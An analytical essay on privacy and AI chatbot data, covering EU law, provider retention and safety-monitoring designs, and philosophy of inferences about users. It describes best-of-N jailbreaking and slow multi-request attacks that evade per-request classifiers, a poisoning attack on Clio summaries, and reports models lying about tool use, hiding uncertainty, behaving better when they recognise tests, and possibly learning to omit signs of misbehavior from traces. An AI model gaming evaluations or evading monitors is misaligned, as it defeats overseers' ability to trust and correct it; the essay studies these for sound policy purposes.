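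Extra safeguards can help a company show that its interests outweigh those of its users. The EDPB suggests replacing names with fake ones, waiting between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. These measures count as extra only if the law does not already require them. A training opt-out may therefore help make training lawful for users who don't opt out. A provider that uses flagged chats despite an opt-out can't rely on that argument for those chats and needs a stronger one, especially if a reviewer has found them harmless.

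Later guidance supports live checks by analogy. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted its final guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The EDPB (2026) noted support in the public consultation for the guidelines' position that legitimate interests may justify a platform's voluntary searches for illegal content. A chatbot's safety classifier performs a similar search, but much of what it looks for, such as distress, is not illegal.

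Opinion 28/2024 also states that regulators can penalize a company that trained a model unlawfully and order corrective measures. But if nobody could realistically obtain personal data from the finished model, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation itself, and the earlier breach should not make that operation unlawful. A misuse classifier that produces only a score would meet this standard more easily than a chatbot, which might repeat a memorized passage.

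### New purposes and research

The GDPR also requires a company to use data only for purposes compatible with its original purposes for collecting the data. If a provider told users from the start that it would train on their chats, training was one of those original purposes. Compatibility is a more serious issue for records that the guides to training opt-outs leave out, such as safety scores.

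To judge compatibility, a company considers the link between the old and new purposes, the context, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences and the safeguards. Using a safety score to improve the classifier that produced it is close to the score's original purpose. Using the memory entry about Mara's pregnancy for the same work is much further from that entry's purpose, which was to personalize her replies. If she consented to the provider remembering her health information, that consent does not cover training.

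The law is more lenient about scientific research. According to an EDPB factsheet (2026), it presumes that research is compatible with whatever purpose the company originally collected the data for. The company still needs a legal ground and appropriate safeguards.

In draft guidelines of April 2026, the EDPB (2026) limits these rules to research that is "genuinely scientific" and lists six factors for deciding what qualifies. A company has to justify the absence of any factor, according to Baker Botts' *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines for Use of Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026). The guidelines also cover commercial research and research that relies on AI, as Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) notes.

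A published study of how often models deceive users, with methods that others can examine, probably counts as research. Training a classifier for use next month looks like product development, even if researchers do the work. An evaluation could be either, but a provider would be unwise to rely on the research rules alone if its main purpose is to decide whether a product is ready for release.

### Health data

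Mara's chat concerns her health, which makes it special-category data. Even if the provider passes the legitimate-interests test, it also needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for such data. These include explicit consent, a substantial public interest set out in law, and research with a basis in EU or national law, but none covers legitimate interests.

Opinion 28/2024 expressly does not analyze this problem, but it cites a strict rule from the Meta case. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Any large collection of chats will include sensitive data, such as people's questions about their symptoms.

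A provider can try to filter such material out. Anthropic says it uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data in the chats it trains on. Filtering could work well enough for training a chatbot to refuse requests for malware, but not for training a self-harm classifier, which needs examples of the conversations the filter would remove.

Even a live check for distress fits no obvious exception unless the user has explicitly consented to it. The GDPR lets a company process health data to protect someone's vital interests, but only if that person is unable to give consent. It would be strange if European law forbade a chatbot from detecting that a user was suicidal, and a court might well interpret the law to avoid that result. Lawmakers could avoid it more reliably by writing an exception that allows such checks but doesn't let the provider train on the conversation.

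### Objections and the proposed AI article

If Mara objected to these uses, a provider relying on legitimate interests would usually have compelling grounds to continue live checks. It would struggle to show that it needed her question about painkillers to train a classifier, since thousands of other harmless questions would work about as well. It would have a stronger case for using a confirmed attacker's new method, which would be harder to replace.

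An objection is most useful before training begins, so the EDPB's suggested waiting period would help. Anthropic tells users that they can object but warns that their rights are limited and that acting on requests about training data is complex.

The Digital Omnibus would make the legal ground for AI development more explicit. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the member states' position of October 2026 adds a GDPR article stating that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Many providers already rely on this ground, although its use for AI training has been legally disputed. The new article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interests, so companies would presumably still have to weigh their interests against people's rights.

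noyb's *AI* calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The Austrian campaign group also describes it as already passed, which is wrong, because the member states have agreed only on what to seek in negotiations. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise expected the position to cause controversy. The European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027.

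The Commission's original proposal would also have given people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI. If that right becomes law, providers could struggle to train on flagged chats from Europeans who have opted out. Another provision would have created an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI dataset despite a company's efforts to remove them. That exception could help a provider train its main model on a large collection of chats, but it would do little for a self-harm classifier, because developers collect sensitive conversations on purpose to build one.

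### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

The record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 don't give providers a reason to store reasoning traces from most chats, though a provider might cite them as one.

The Act's logging rules cover *high-risk* systems, such as software for selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These systems must automatically record events that help people trace how the systems worked and spot risks. Providers and the organizations using the systems must keep the logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months. A general chatbot answering a question about nausea is not usually high-risk, but that could change if Mara's employer used it to decide whom to promote.

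The high-risk rules do not apply yet. KIberblick reports that the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which postponed deadlines in the Act, has been in force since July. Even when the rules do apply, the Act requires a record of relevant events and does not mention a model's private reasoning. A log could show when the system ran, which version it used, what it recommended and who reviewed the result. A company that also wanted to keep the reasoning trace would have to show why those details were not enough.

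Separate duties cover serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider of a high-risk system must generally report one within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models already have to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

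These incident duties can justify keeping a particular trace. If a user was seriously harmed after following a chatbot's advice, the trace might help investigators find out whether the model had detected the danger. Deleting the trace once the company knew about the harm would be hard to defend.

The Act requires companies to report what they know about an incident, but it does not tell them to archive every conversation in case one occurs. It would be better to keep traces for a short fixed period, then delete them automatically unless they are linked to a reported incident. A provider could argue that it has to keep every trace because it may not hear about an incident until weeks later. That argument has some force, but it would justify storing almost anything about anyone.

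### When the inference is the safety measure

Age prediction differs from the other uses because the safeguard depends on a guess about the user. OpenAI applies ChatGPT's restrictions for teenagers based on its estimate of who is under 18, so removing that estimate would remove the restrictions.

The legitimate-interests test can favor predicting whether a user is under 18 from existing account information. Asking every user for an identity document would probably be more accurate, but it would be more intrusive and affect hundreds of millions of adults. Prediction spares most of them from having to provide one. The provider only needs to know whether the user is under 18, so it doesn't need an exact age or a permanent list of the conversation topics used to make the prediction.

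An adult whom the system misclassifies as a teenager will notice the restrictions, but has to hand over a selfie or identity document to correct the mistake. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would choose the teenage version when it was unsure of a user's age, deliberately accepting more of these mistakes.

Teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults have little reason to appeal. If OpenAI counted only appeals, it would hear from adults mistaken for teenagers but miss most of the opposite errors, and might conclude that the system was too strict. To measure both errors, it needs a group of people whose ages it knows from another source, including teenagers who have agreed to take part with their parents' permission.

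The right to object is also difficult to apply here. A user who refuses age prediction could verify their age or accept the teenage version, but if users could refuse all three, the safeguard would be optional for the people it is meant to protect. OpenAI promises to stop predicting a user's age once they have verified it, which is a sensible limit. It could also delete the earlier estimates, since they no longer protect anyone.

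### Testing new models on old conversations

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of building evaluations from real chats. Its researchers first described the approach in December 2025. OpenAI removed identifying details from conversations, and the researchers then had a newer model answer them again.

A fuller study from June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers picked messages at random, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the model under test write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content that OpenAI prohibits or lying about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers made the same measurements on real traffic to check their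 predictions.

The study included only users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. That setting is on by default, so many of them may never have chosen it. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and businesses that build on OpenAI's models. Software removed account details and other identifying information before the tests, and the paper reports only totals and comparisons.

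OpenAI has a fairly good argument that it needs real conversations, because models often recognize artificial tests and may behave better during them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic. It almost always recognized traditional evaluations made mostly of synthetic examples as tests.

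The simulation also predicted changes better than OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts. In 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15.

The method still made some large errors. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web tool to do arithmetic but present this as a search ("calculator hacking") 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better on the researchers' main measure than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

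OpenAI acknowledges that the simulation cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A provider therefore cannot legally justify reusing a million ordinary chats by pointing to a catastrophe so rare that the chats are unlikely to contain it.

Recent conversations gave better predictions than older ones, which suggests a provider doesn't need to keep test material for years. OpenAI's de-identified chats may also still be personal data, if the details left in them could identify someone. The EDPB has asked for comments on its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), so the standard for deciding this may change.

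OpenAI has disclosed other uses of past conversations. In one project, it used models to find chats in which the user's mood had worsened and check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. OpenAI reports that these chats were about twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for how models should behave. Again, the company used only chats from people whose settings allowed it. But concluding that someone became upset creates new information about that person, and few people who read "Improve the model for everyone" would guess that it covers inferring their mood.

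The company also simulated the internal release of GPT-5.5 using 120,000 records of its employees working with coding agents. Employees may understand the research better than ordinary users, but may also find it harder to refuse.

### The people who are missing

Excluding everyone who has opted out respects their choice, but it can make the remaining data misleading. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 chats, one from each user, and 0.1% of the chats are dangerous. Of the users who wrote the dangerous chats, 80% opt out of training, perhaps to hide what they are doing, compared with 60% of everyone else.

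| | Dangerous chats | Other chats | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.10% |
| Opted out | 800 | 599,400 | 0.13% |
| Available for training | 200 | 399,600 | 0.05% |

If 20% of dangerous users and 40% of other users stay in the sample, the provider would see only about half the true rate of dangerous chats. A larger sample would not fix this, because dangerous users would still be underrepresented. When dangerous chats are rare, the rate in the sample is roughly the true rate times the share of dangerous users who stay in, divided by the share of other users who stay in. A true rate of 0.1% would therefore appear as about 0.05% (0.1% × 20% ÷ 40%).

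The provider could correct the estimate if it knew both opt-out rates. It could roughly estimate those rates by running its live check on all chats and keeping only two totals, the number of flags among people who opted out and the number among people who did not. It would have to adjust for the classifier's mistakes but would not need to store anyone's conversation.

But two totals can't replace the missing examples. If everyone who used a certain attack method had opted out, the remaining chats would contain no examples of it for training a classifier. The provider would also have only 200 dangerous chats to train on, compared with 400 if both groups had opted out at the same 60% rate.

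Opt-outs can distort data about harmless users as well. Someone with a stigmatized illness may be more likely to opt out than someone who asks for recipes. A chatbot tested on the remaining chats could then appear better at handling medical questions than it is.

Williams and colleagues could not detect this problem because they checked their forecasts against later ChatGPT traffic that excluded the same groups. The comparison shows that their method can predict behavior among the remaining users, but it provides no direct evidence about people who opted out, so they describe their estimates as most representative of the filtered traffic.

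### Synthetic conversations and volunteers

Synthetic data are the most obvious way to fill the gap without using private chats. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, advises companies to consider synthetic data before they collect personal data. The guidelines cover only web scraping, but the reasoning applies more strongly to private conversations, which people have not published.

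How well invented examples work depends on the use. A classifier that sorts messages usually behaves the same whether an example is real or invented. In 2025, Anthropic described how it had trained classifiers to block questions about chemical weapons. The training conversations were mostly synthetic, written by models from a list of permitted and prohibited topics. A provider that can do this has less reason to claim that it needs real users' chats. But the classifier may still miss a method that nobody thought to include, so the provider might reasonably add a small number of confirmed attacks to the training data.

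Synthetic conversations are a poorer substitute for real ones in evaluations if the tested model can recognize them, but they may still be good enough to compare models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ranked 11 models by their replies to real public chats and got almost the same order as Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses synthetic conversations. They caution that both methods may mainly have measured general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, rather than the rarer and more serious behavior that Petri is designed to detect.

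The public chats came from WildChat, a project that offered people free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 if they agreed to let it publish their conversations without identifying details. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models answer about 100,000 of these chats and compared the results with ChatGPT's real traffic.

The volunteers' chats were surprisingly useful for their age. Predictions based on them were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT traffic. Errors were about 37 times as large for categories of misbehavior linked to AI agents, which work through long tasks using tools, as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two messages from the user, so they could not show much about a task that takes hours.

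Sheahan and Carroll also tested whether the judge needed to see the models' reasoning traces. Without them, the average error for misbehavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it rose about threefold for one category, in which a model hides its uncertainty. A provider therefore has a reason to use traces when testing for hidden uncertainty, but a weaker reason to collect them for every kind of test. The models wrote new traces for this test, so the result does not support keeping the traces a model wrote when it first answered a user.

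Paid volunteers could produce longer and more recent conversations, and a provider could ask for their explicit consent to use health data. For example, pregnant women could agree to submit questions about medicines, and doctors could rate the answers. But volunteers may leave out embarrassing details that people tell a chatbot in private, and their consent would not cover a manager or relative they mentioned.

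Few people planning an attack would volunteer. Providers can pay security experts to imitate them, which produces realistic attacks but does not show how often real ones occur. Providers still have to count flags in live traffic to learn that.

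## Can misuse be monitored without the provider keeping the records?

A provider can watch for misuse without keeping a readable copy of every conversation, but someone has to keep some record, because a system that deletes each request as soon as it has answered cannot detect that today's request continues one from last week. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold these records. By autumn both planned to let some business customers hold their own, but neither gave people with ordinary accounts that choice.

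### Attacks spread over many requests

Many businesses that handle confidential material use AI models under zero data retention. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company now requires everything these models receive and write to be stored for 30 days, even when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

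One of Anthropic's reasons is an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Suppose each version has a 0.5% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 versions works is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A classifier that checks each request separately evaluates it without the other attempts, as a single request that the model will almost certainly refuse.

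A provider could catch this particular attack without storing any text. It could count the refusals on each account, and several hundred in an afternoon would stand out.

The better argument for keeping text is that harmful requests can look harmless one at a time. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Network administrators ask such questions every day, so each might get a low safety score. To spot the sequence, the system needs the text or at least a note of what each question was about, and that note would be another generated record.

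This explains why a provider might keep data for a while, but not why the period should be 30 days. An attacker who knows the limit can work more slowly.

### From June to November

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that it could do real damage to the company's business if competitors did not follow. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, health care providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted how its own staff used them.

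OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI acknowledged that some serious risks show only across several interactions, but said that automated systems could look for them without letting its staff read the conversations. It was testing the system with early customers and promised to publish a technical paper in September.

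Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar plan in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The planned system would store the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic had worked on it with more than 100 customers and a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

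Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a 30-day minimum retention period by default, and on 9 November the company extended it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The temporary exception covers the Fable models but not Mythos. It is mainly for customers' own internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. The headline of Willing's article, that Anthropic dropped its retention requirement, is therefore an overstatement.

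In late November, Anthropic still said Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would arrive in phases from the autumn. OpenAI seems to have got further. By then, its developer guide listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing among its data controls and included instructions for customers to set up their own storage for it. The guide also cites an appendix of a technical whitepaper on the system, so the promised paper exists.

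### Who can read what

The two companies now offer several arrangements, and the differences between one company's own options can be larger than those between the companies.

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who holds the encryption keys | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the customer's cloud company | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Flagged conversations, if an approved reviewer opens them |
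| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with every option on | The customer | The customer | No conversations |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer | The category and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI | The customer, according to the August preview | The category and severity of an alert, and content only if the law requires human review |
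| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI can read the content | Flagged conversations |

Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, staff cannot normally open a stored conversation. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything it is legally required to keep.

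Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would move the storage and the human review to the customer. Anthropic's software would analyze a rolling window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody had stolen an employee's login. The flags would go straight to the customer, whose staff would decide what to do. A customer has to switch on the storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately, so a company that chose only the storage would not get everything in the table.

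The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. They couldn't be completely free to set those policies, because the software would have nothing to compare if a customer deleted its logs every hour.

The announcement does not describe any signal that Anthropic itself would receive. This gap matters because some customers may be the attackers. A front company that received an alert about its own hacking would ignore it. A bank whose employee had misused the model would want to investigate, but it might prefer that Anthropic never found out.

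Private Safety Processing is clearer about this. When the software finds a pattern, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can look up the conversations in its own systems and, if it appeals, choose which to show OpenAI.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports that Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Both relied on derived signals, and Gogia doubted that any system could detect behavior over time without retaining some information. Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position with its September plan.

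According to its developer guide, OpenAI can still withdraw zero data retention for a model from a particular customer by notifying it in writing. It then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, an arrangement called Private Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead impose Safety Retention, which lets it store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. A business that chose OpenAI to avoid Anthropic's rule could therefore end up under a similar one.

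All of the encrypted designs share a difficulty. Encryption protects a stored conversation, but the monitoring software needs a decrypted copy to read it. Customers need assurance that nobody can look at that copy and that the software sends back only what the provider has described. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses two partial answers. *Confidential computing* runs a program in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot inspect. *Remote attestation* lets an outsider check which program is running there.

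Tetali also lists problems that remain, including appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, a customer that has verified that the program returns only a category and a severity has to check again whenever the provider installs a new version. Gogia thought the design was entirely feasible and that verifying it was the hard part.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention has exceptions even without a safety investigation. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected image for manual review. Its developer guide lists services that zero data retention does not cover, such as uploaded files, stored conversations and fine-tuning, in which a customer trains its own version of a model. To speed up repeated requests, OpenAI may also keep numbers the model computed from a prompt, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours. Anthropic does something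 similar with coded fingerprints of prompts, and warns that its zero data retention agreement may not cover data that a web search sends to other companies.

Safety scores are a less obvious exception. OpenAI's ordinary abuse-monitoring logs can contain customer content (prompts and responses) and information derived from it, "such as classifier outputs". Zero data retention removes the customer content from those logs, but OpenAI's guide does not say that it also removes the classifier outputs, so a score could remain after the conversation is gone. Willing sensibly advises businesses to ask providers whether they also delete metadata and safety signals.

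### An alert is also an inference

The signal that reaches OpenAI may be only a few words long, such as "biological misuse, high severity", but it is an accusation against somebody, and it could be wrong.

Suppose Mara works in a hospital laboratory and spends a week asking her employer's AI assistant how a dangerous bacterium survives disinfection. She is writing a cleaning protocol, but the software reports a possible biological threat. Her employer can find the conversations and connect them to her, so the alert is personal data for the employer. OpenAI might know only that a hospital's account triggered an alert. By the reasoning in the Banco Popular case, the alert might not be personal data for OpenAI unless it could identify the user, which would be easy if the customer were a doctor working alone.

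The design that protects the text also makes the accusation harder for OpenAI to check. OpenAI can see the conversations only if the hospital shares them, and the hospital may be unwilling to do so if they mention patients. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to suspend the hospital based only on a category and a severity. A provider that enforces its rules this way should give customers time to respond before it acts, at least when the danger is not immediate.

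OpenAI has a separate system that checks whether AI agents are following their instructions. *Misalignment monitoring* rightly tells developers that a flag means somebody should review the agent's actions, and that it does not establish that the user broke a rule. The alerts are very short. *Retrieve a safety alert* lists four possible categories: unintended data transfer, unintended data access, unintended destructive activity and "other". Customers with zero data retention do not get the accompanying description, but it only restates the category. They do get reference numbers for the request and response, but they can use them only if they have kept their own records.

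Customer-controlled storage also changes who is likely to read Mara's chats. The logs are now in her employer's cloud account, under its keys, and a colleague on the security team reviews the flags. Her question about morning sickness should not trigger an alert for cyberattacks or bioweapons, but a colleague investigating her questions about bacteria might come across it if she asked them in the same week. A bank or hospital may be glad that the provider's staff cannot see its secrets, but Mara might reasonably have preferred that a stranger at the provider read her chats rather than a colleague.

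### People with ordinary accounts

Mara gets none of these protections when she uses her own account. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic says its 30-day rule changed nothing for its consumer plans because it already stored those conversations. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is also a business product.

Some of this difference makes sense because a large company has signed a contract, has a security team and usually wants to catch an intruder. If individuals held the only copies of their own logs, an attacker could delete the evidence, and alerting attackers to their own attacks would achieve nothing.

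That reason doesn't justify letting staff read ordinary users' chats. A provider could store consumer conversations itself and encrypt them so that normally only the monitoring software could open them. It could let a reviewer decrypt a conversation after a serious flag, and it could log each decryption. Anthropic already restricts access to its 30-day business data and keeps a permanent log. Extending both controls to consumer data would not require Mara to hold a key.

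### Summaries in place of conversations

Anthropic had earlier tried to limit how much its staff read by showing them summaries of large groups of chats. It published this system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning, then groups similar ones. The model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that are too small, and a final automated check looks for descriptions that could still identify somebody. An analyst might therefore see that several thousand people had asked about telling an employer they were ill, without seeing what Mara wrote.

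Anthropic tested the privacy of this process by having a model rate the text at different stages on a five-point scale, and found that very little private information remained in the final descriptions. Because a language model did the rating, the test could have missed disclosures that such models tend to overlook.

Anthropic also used Clio to find misuse across accounts, including a network that was using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a clear violation. To act on such findings, Anthropic has to identify the accounts involved, so it lets a limited number of authorized staff trace a group back to its accounts. Clio also needs conversations to summarize, and Anthropic left out customers with zero data retention. Clio therefore reduces how many chats people read without reducing how many Anthropic stores.

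A later paper, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), describes an attack on Clio's protections. The attacker plants conversations that resemble a target's, so that Clio groups them with the target's and includes the target's details in the group's description. In tests on invented medical chats, an attacker who could see Clio's output and knew a person's basic demographics and one symptom could sometimes recover more of that person's medical history.

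*Urania* (2025) offers a firmer guarantee through *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that the results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. This works well for studying what people in general use chatbots for, but it is poorly suited to catching an individual attacker because it deliberately hides each user's contribution.

### Cleaning the reasoning trace

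A provider that wants to keep reasoning traces for its monitors could remove the personal details first. Green and colleagues found that telling open models to use placeholders in their reasoning hardly ever worked, but two studies from 2026 suggest that other methods, or better models, may be more effective.

*Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* tried to make models leave personal details out of their reasoning, so that nobody has to remove them afterward. It compared written instructions with fine-tuning on examples of privacy-conscious reasoning. The strongest models responded best to instructions, while weaker ones needed fine-tuning. Both methods substantially reduced leakage, with little reported loss in answer quality.

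*Safer Reasoning Traces* measured how often models repeated 11 kinds of personal information from a prompt, giving more weight to the riskier kinds. Step-by-step reasoning increased the leakage. Longer reasoning increased it further in some model families and reduced it in others. The study also tested four filters that catch personal details after the model has written them, ranging from fixed rules to a second language model. No filter was best for every model, so a provider would have to test its choice again whenever it released a new model.

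This kind of cleaning mainly targets details such as names, addresses and account numbers. The sentence "she is probably pregnant" contains none of them, so a filter could leave it unchanged. The filter would make it harder for a stranger to connect the guess to Mara, but the provider would still have the guess, and would still know it was about her if it stored the trace under her account.

Whether a cleaned trace is still useful depends on what the monitor is looking for. If a model reasons about how to break into a company's network, its plan is just as clear with "Company A" in place of the company's name. But to connect several requests, the monitor needs each target to have the same placeholder in every trace. If a target is "Company A" in one trace and "Company F" in the next, the cleaning has removed the pattern the provider stored the traces to find.

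Other monitors need the details that a filter removes. Suppose an agent sends Mara's medical letter to the wrong Dr. Martin. If the filter replaced both addresses with "email address", the trace would show only an agent sending a letter to a doctor, and the monitor couldn't detect the mistake.

Rewarding a model for producing cleaner reasoning traces may also teach it to leave out signs of misbehavior along with people's addresses. A safer approach is to let a monitor read the original trace while the model works, then delete the trace or clean the stored copy. OpenAI's system for checking agents already reads their reasoning and can stop some conversations in progress. It sometimes finds a problem only after the agent has acted, so a provider using this approach would need to keep the original trace at least until the check is finished.

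## What moral claim does a person have over inferences about them?

Mara freely told the chatbot that she had been sick every morning, and she wanted it to consider what that meant. If the model infers that she is pregnant, it is not obvious that anyone has wronged her. Some philosophers hold that people who freely share facts have no complaint about what is inferred from them. Others think a person can share one fact and still keep a right over another that follows from it. They disagree less about what a company does with the inference, because both sides accept that some later uses can be wrong.

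### Control and access

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive accounts of privacy, which describe what people protect as private, from normative accounts, which treat privacy as a valuable interest or a right. Philosophers who defend a right to privacy disagree about what violates it. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, describes two main camps. Control theorists hold that a person's loss of the right kind of control over her personal information is enough to violate the right. Access theorists often add that somebody must actually gain access to the information.

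Suppose the provider stores a reasoning trace containing the model's guess about Mara for 30 days, and nobody opens it. On a control theory, she may have a complaint as soon as the guess is stored in a file she cannot see or delete. On an access theory, she has no complaint until someone reads it. It is less clear whether a classifier that scores the trace has accessed it in the sense that matters. If every program that processes a text counts as accessing it, then even a spell checker would invade people's privacy. A better test might be whether the program's output changes how anyone treats her.

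The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made the best-known objection to control theories. As *Don't Look* (Munch, 2021) recounts it, people lose control over their information as soon as somebody else gets an X-ray device that could reveal it. But it seems wrong to say that the device's owner has violated anyone's privacy before using it. A provider that could decrypt every trace but hasn't is in much the same position. It may not have violated Mara's privacy yet, but she could still reasonably want a rule about when it may look.

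Both theories fit true inferences better than false ones. If the company infers that Mara is pregnant when she actually has a stomach infection, it hasn't learned of a pregnancy, so her complaint is that it has misdescribed her. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a job applicant who accepts that an employer's record of their past jobs is accurate but disputes that it is evidence of poor integrity. Mara can likewise accept the record "sick every morning for two weeks" but dispute that it shows she is pregnant.

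### Can someone give away an inference by accident?

In a 1975 article, Thomson imagined someone who owns a picture and has a right that others not look at it. Thomson thought the owner waived that right by inviting people to look, or by carelessly leaving the picture where they could hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that by the same logic, the owner would also waive any right over what viewers can infer from the picture, such as where the owner went to school.

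Rumbold and Wilson argue that people who share a fact can keep a right to privacy over what others infer from it. Their main premise is that people can waive a right only by intending to, and people often share a fact without intending to reveal everything that follows from it. In their example, an actress named Annabel posts her DNA online to promote medical research. A geneticist works out from it that she has a rare disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that the geneticist has violated her right to privacy, because she meant to publish her genetic code but not her diagnosis.

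A real case from 2014 closely resembles a chatbot's distress score. Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar that scanned public tweets for signs of distress. It alerted users when someone they followed seemed to be struggling, but did not tell that person. The charity said privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. Following a public outcry, it took the app offline permanently nine days after launch.

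Rumbold and Wilson think this kind of analysis violates privacy because most people treat suicidal thoughts as a private matter. They would allow researchers to look for signs of flu in public tweets, since flu carries no stigma. Mara's claim seems stronger than that of the people whose tweets Radar scanned, because she wrote in a private chat. But a chatbot that detects distress can offer help to the person who expressed it, whereas Radar alerted other people.

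They accept an awkward consequence of their view, that Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's right if he met her at a party and deliberately deduced her disorder from her stories, even if he never told anyone. But they hold that nobody can have a duty to avoid unavoidable inferences, though there may still be a duty not to pass them on. They also hold that an infringement can be justified, as when someone tells the family that a sister has lost her job so that they can support her.

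By this reasoning, Mara's complaint about the guess in the trace is weak because the model could hardly avoid making it. She has a stronger complaint about the memory entry, since the model did not need to save it.

Rumbold and Wilson also exclude judgments of character, such as whether someone is wise or modest, because other people make those judgments and the person does not hold them as private information. A score that rates a request as an attempt at misuse resembles a judgment of character, but a distress score does not, because it estimates how Mara feels.

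### Can innocent steps lead to a violation?

Mainz defends the opposite view, the *Inference Principle*, which holds that someone who obtains information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom infers that Smith's kidneys are not working properly. Smith did not know that dialysis implied this and did not want Tom to know it, but Mainz thinks Tom has done nothing wrong.

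The argument has three premises: Tom learned about the dialysis legitimately, from Smith, and about its causes from a medical textbook; combining the two is unobjectionable; and a series of unobjectionable steps from an unobjectionable starting point cannot end in a violation. Mainz compares the last premise to Robert Nozick's theory of justice, which holds that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just one through just steps. Mainz thinks the principle also applies when a machine draws the inference, as when a data scientist uses a model to predict a neighbor's vote from his pickup truck.

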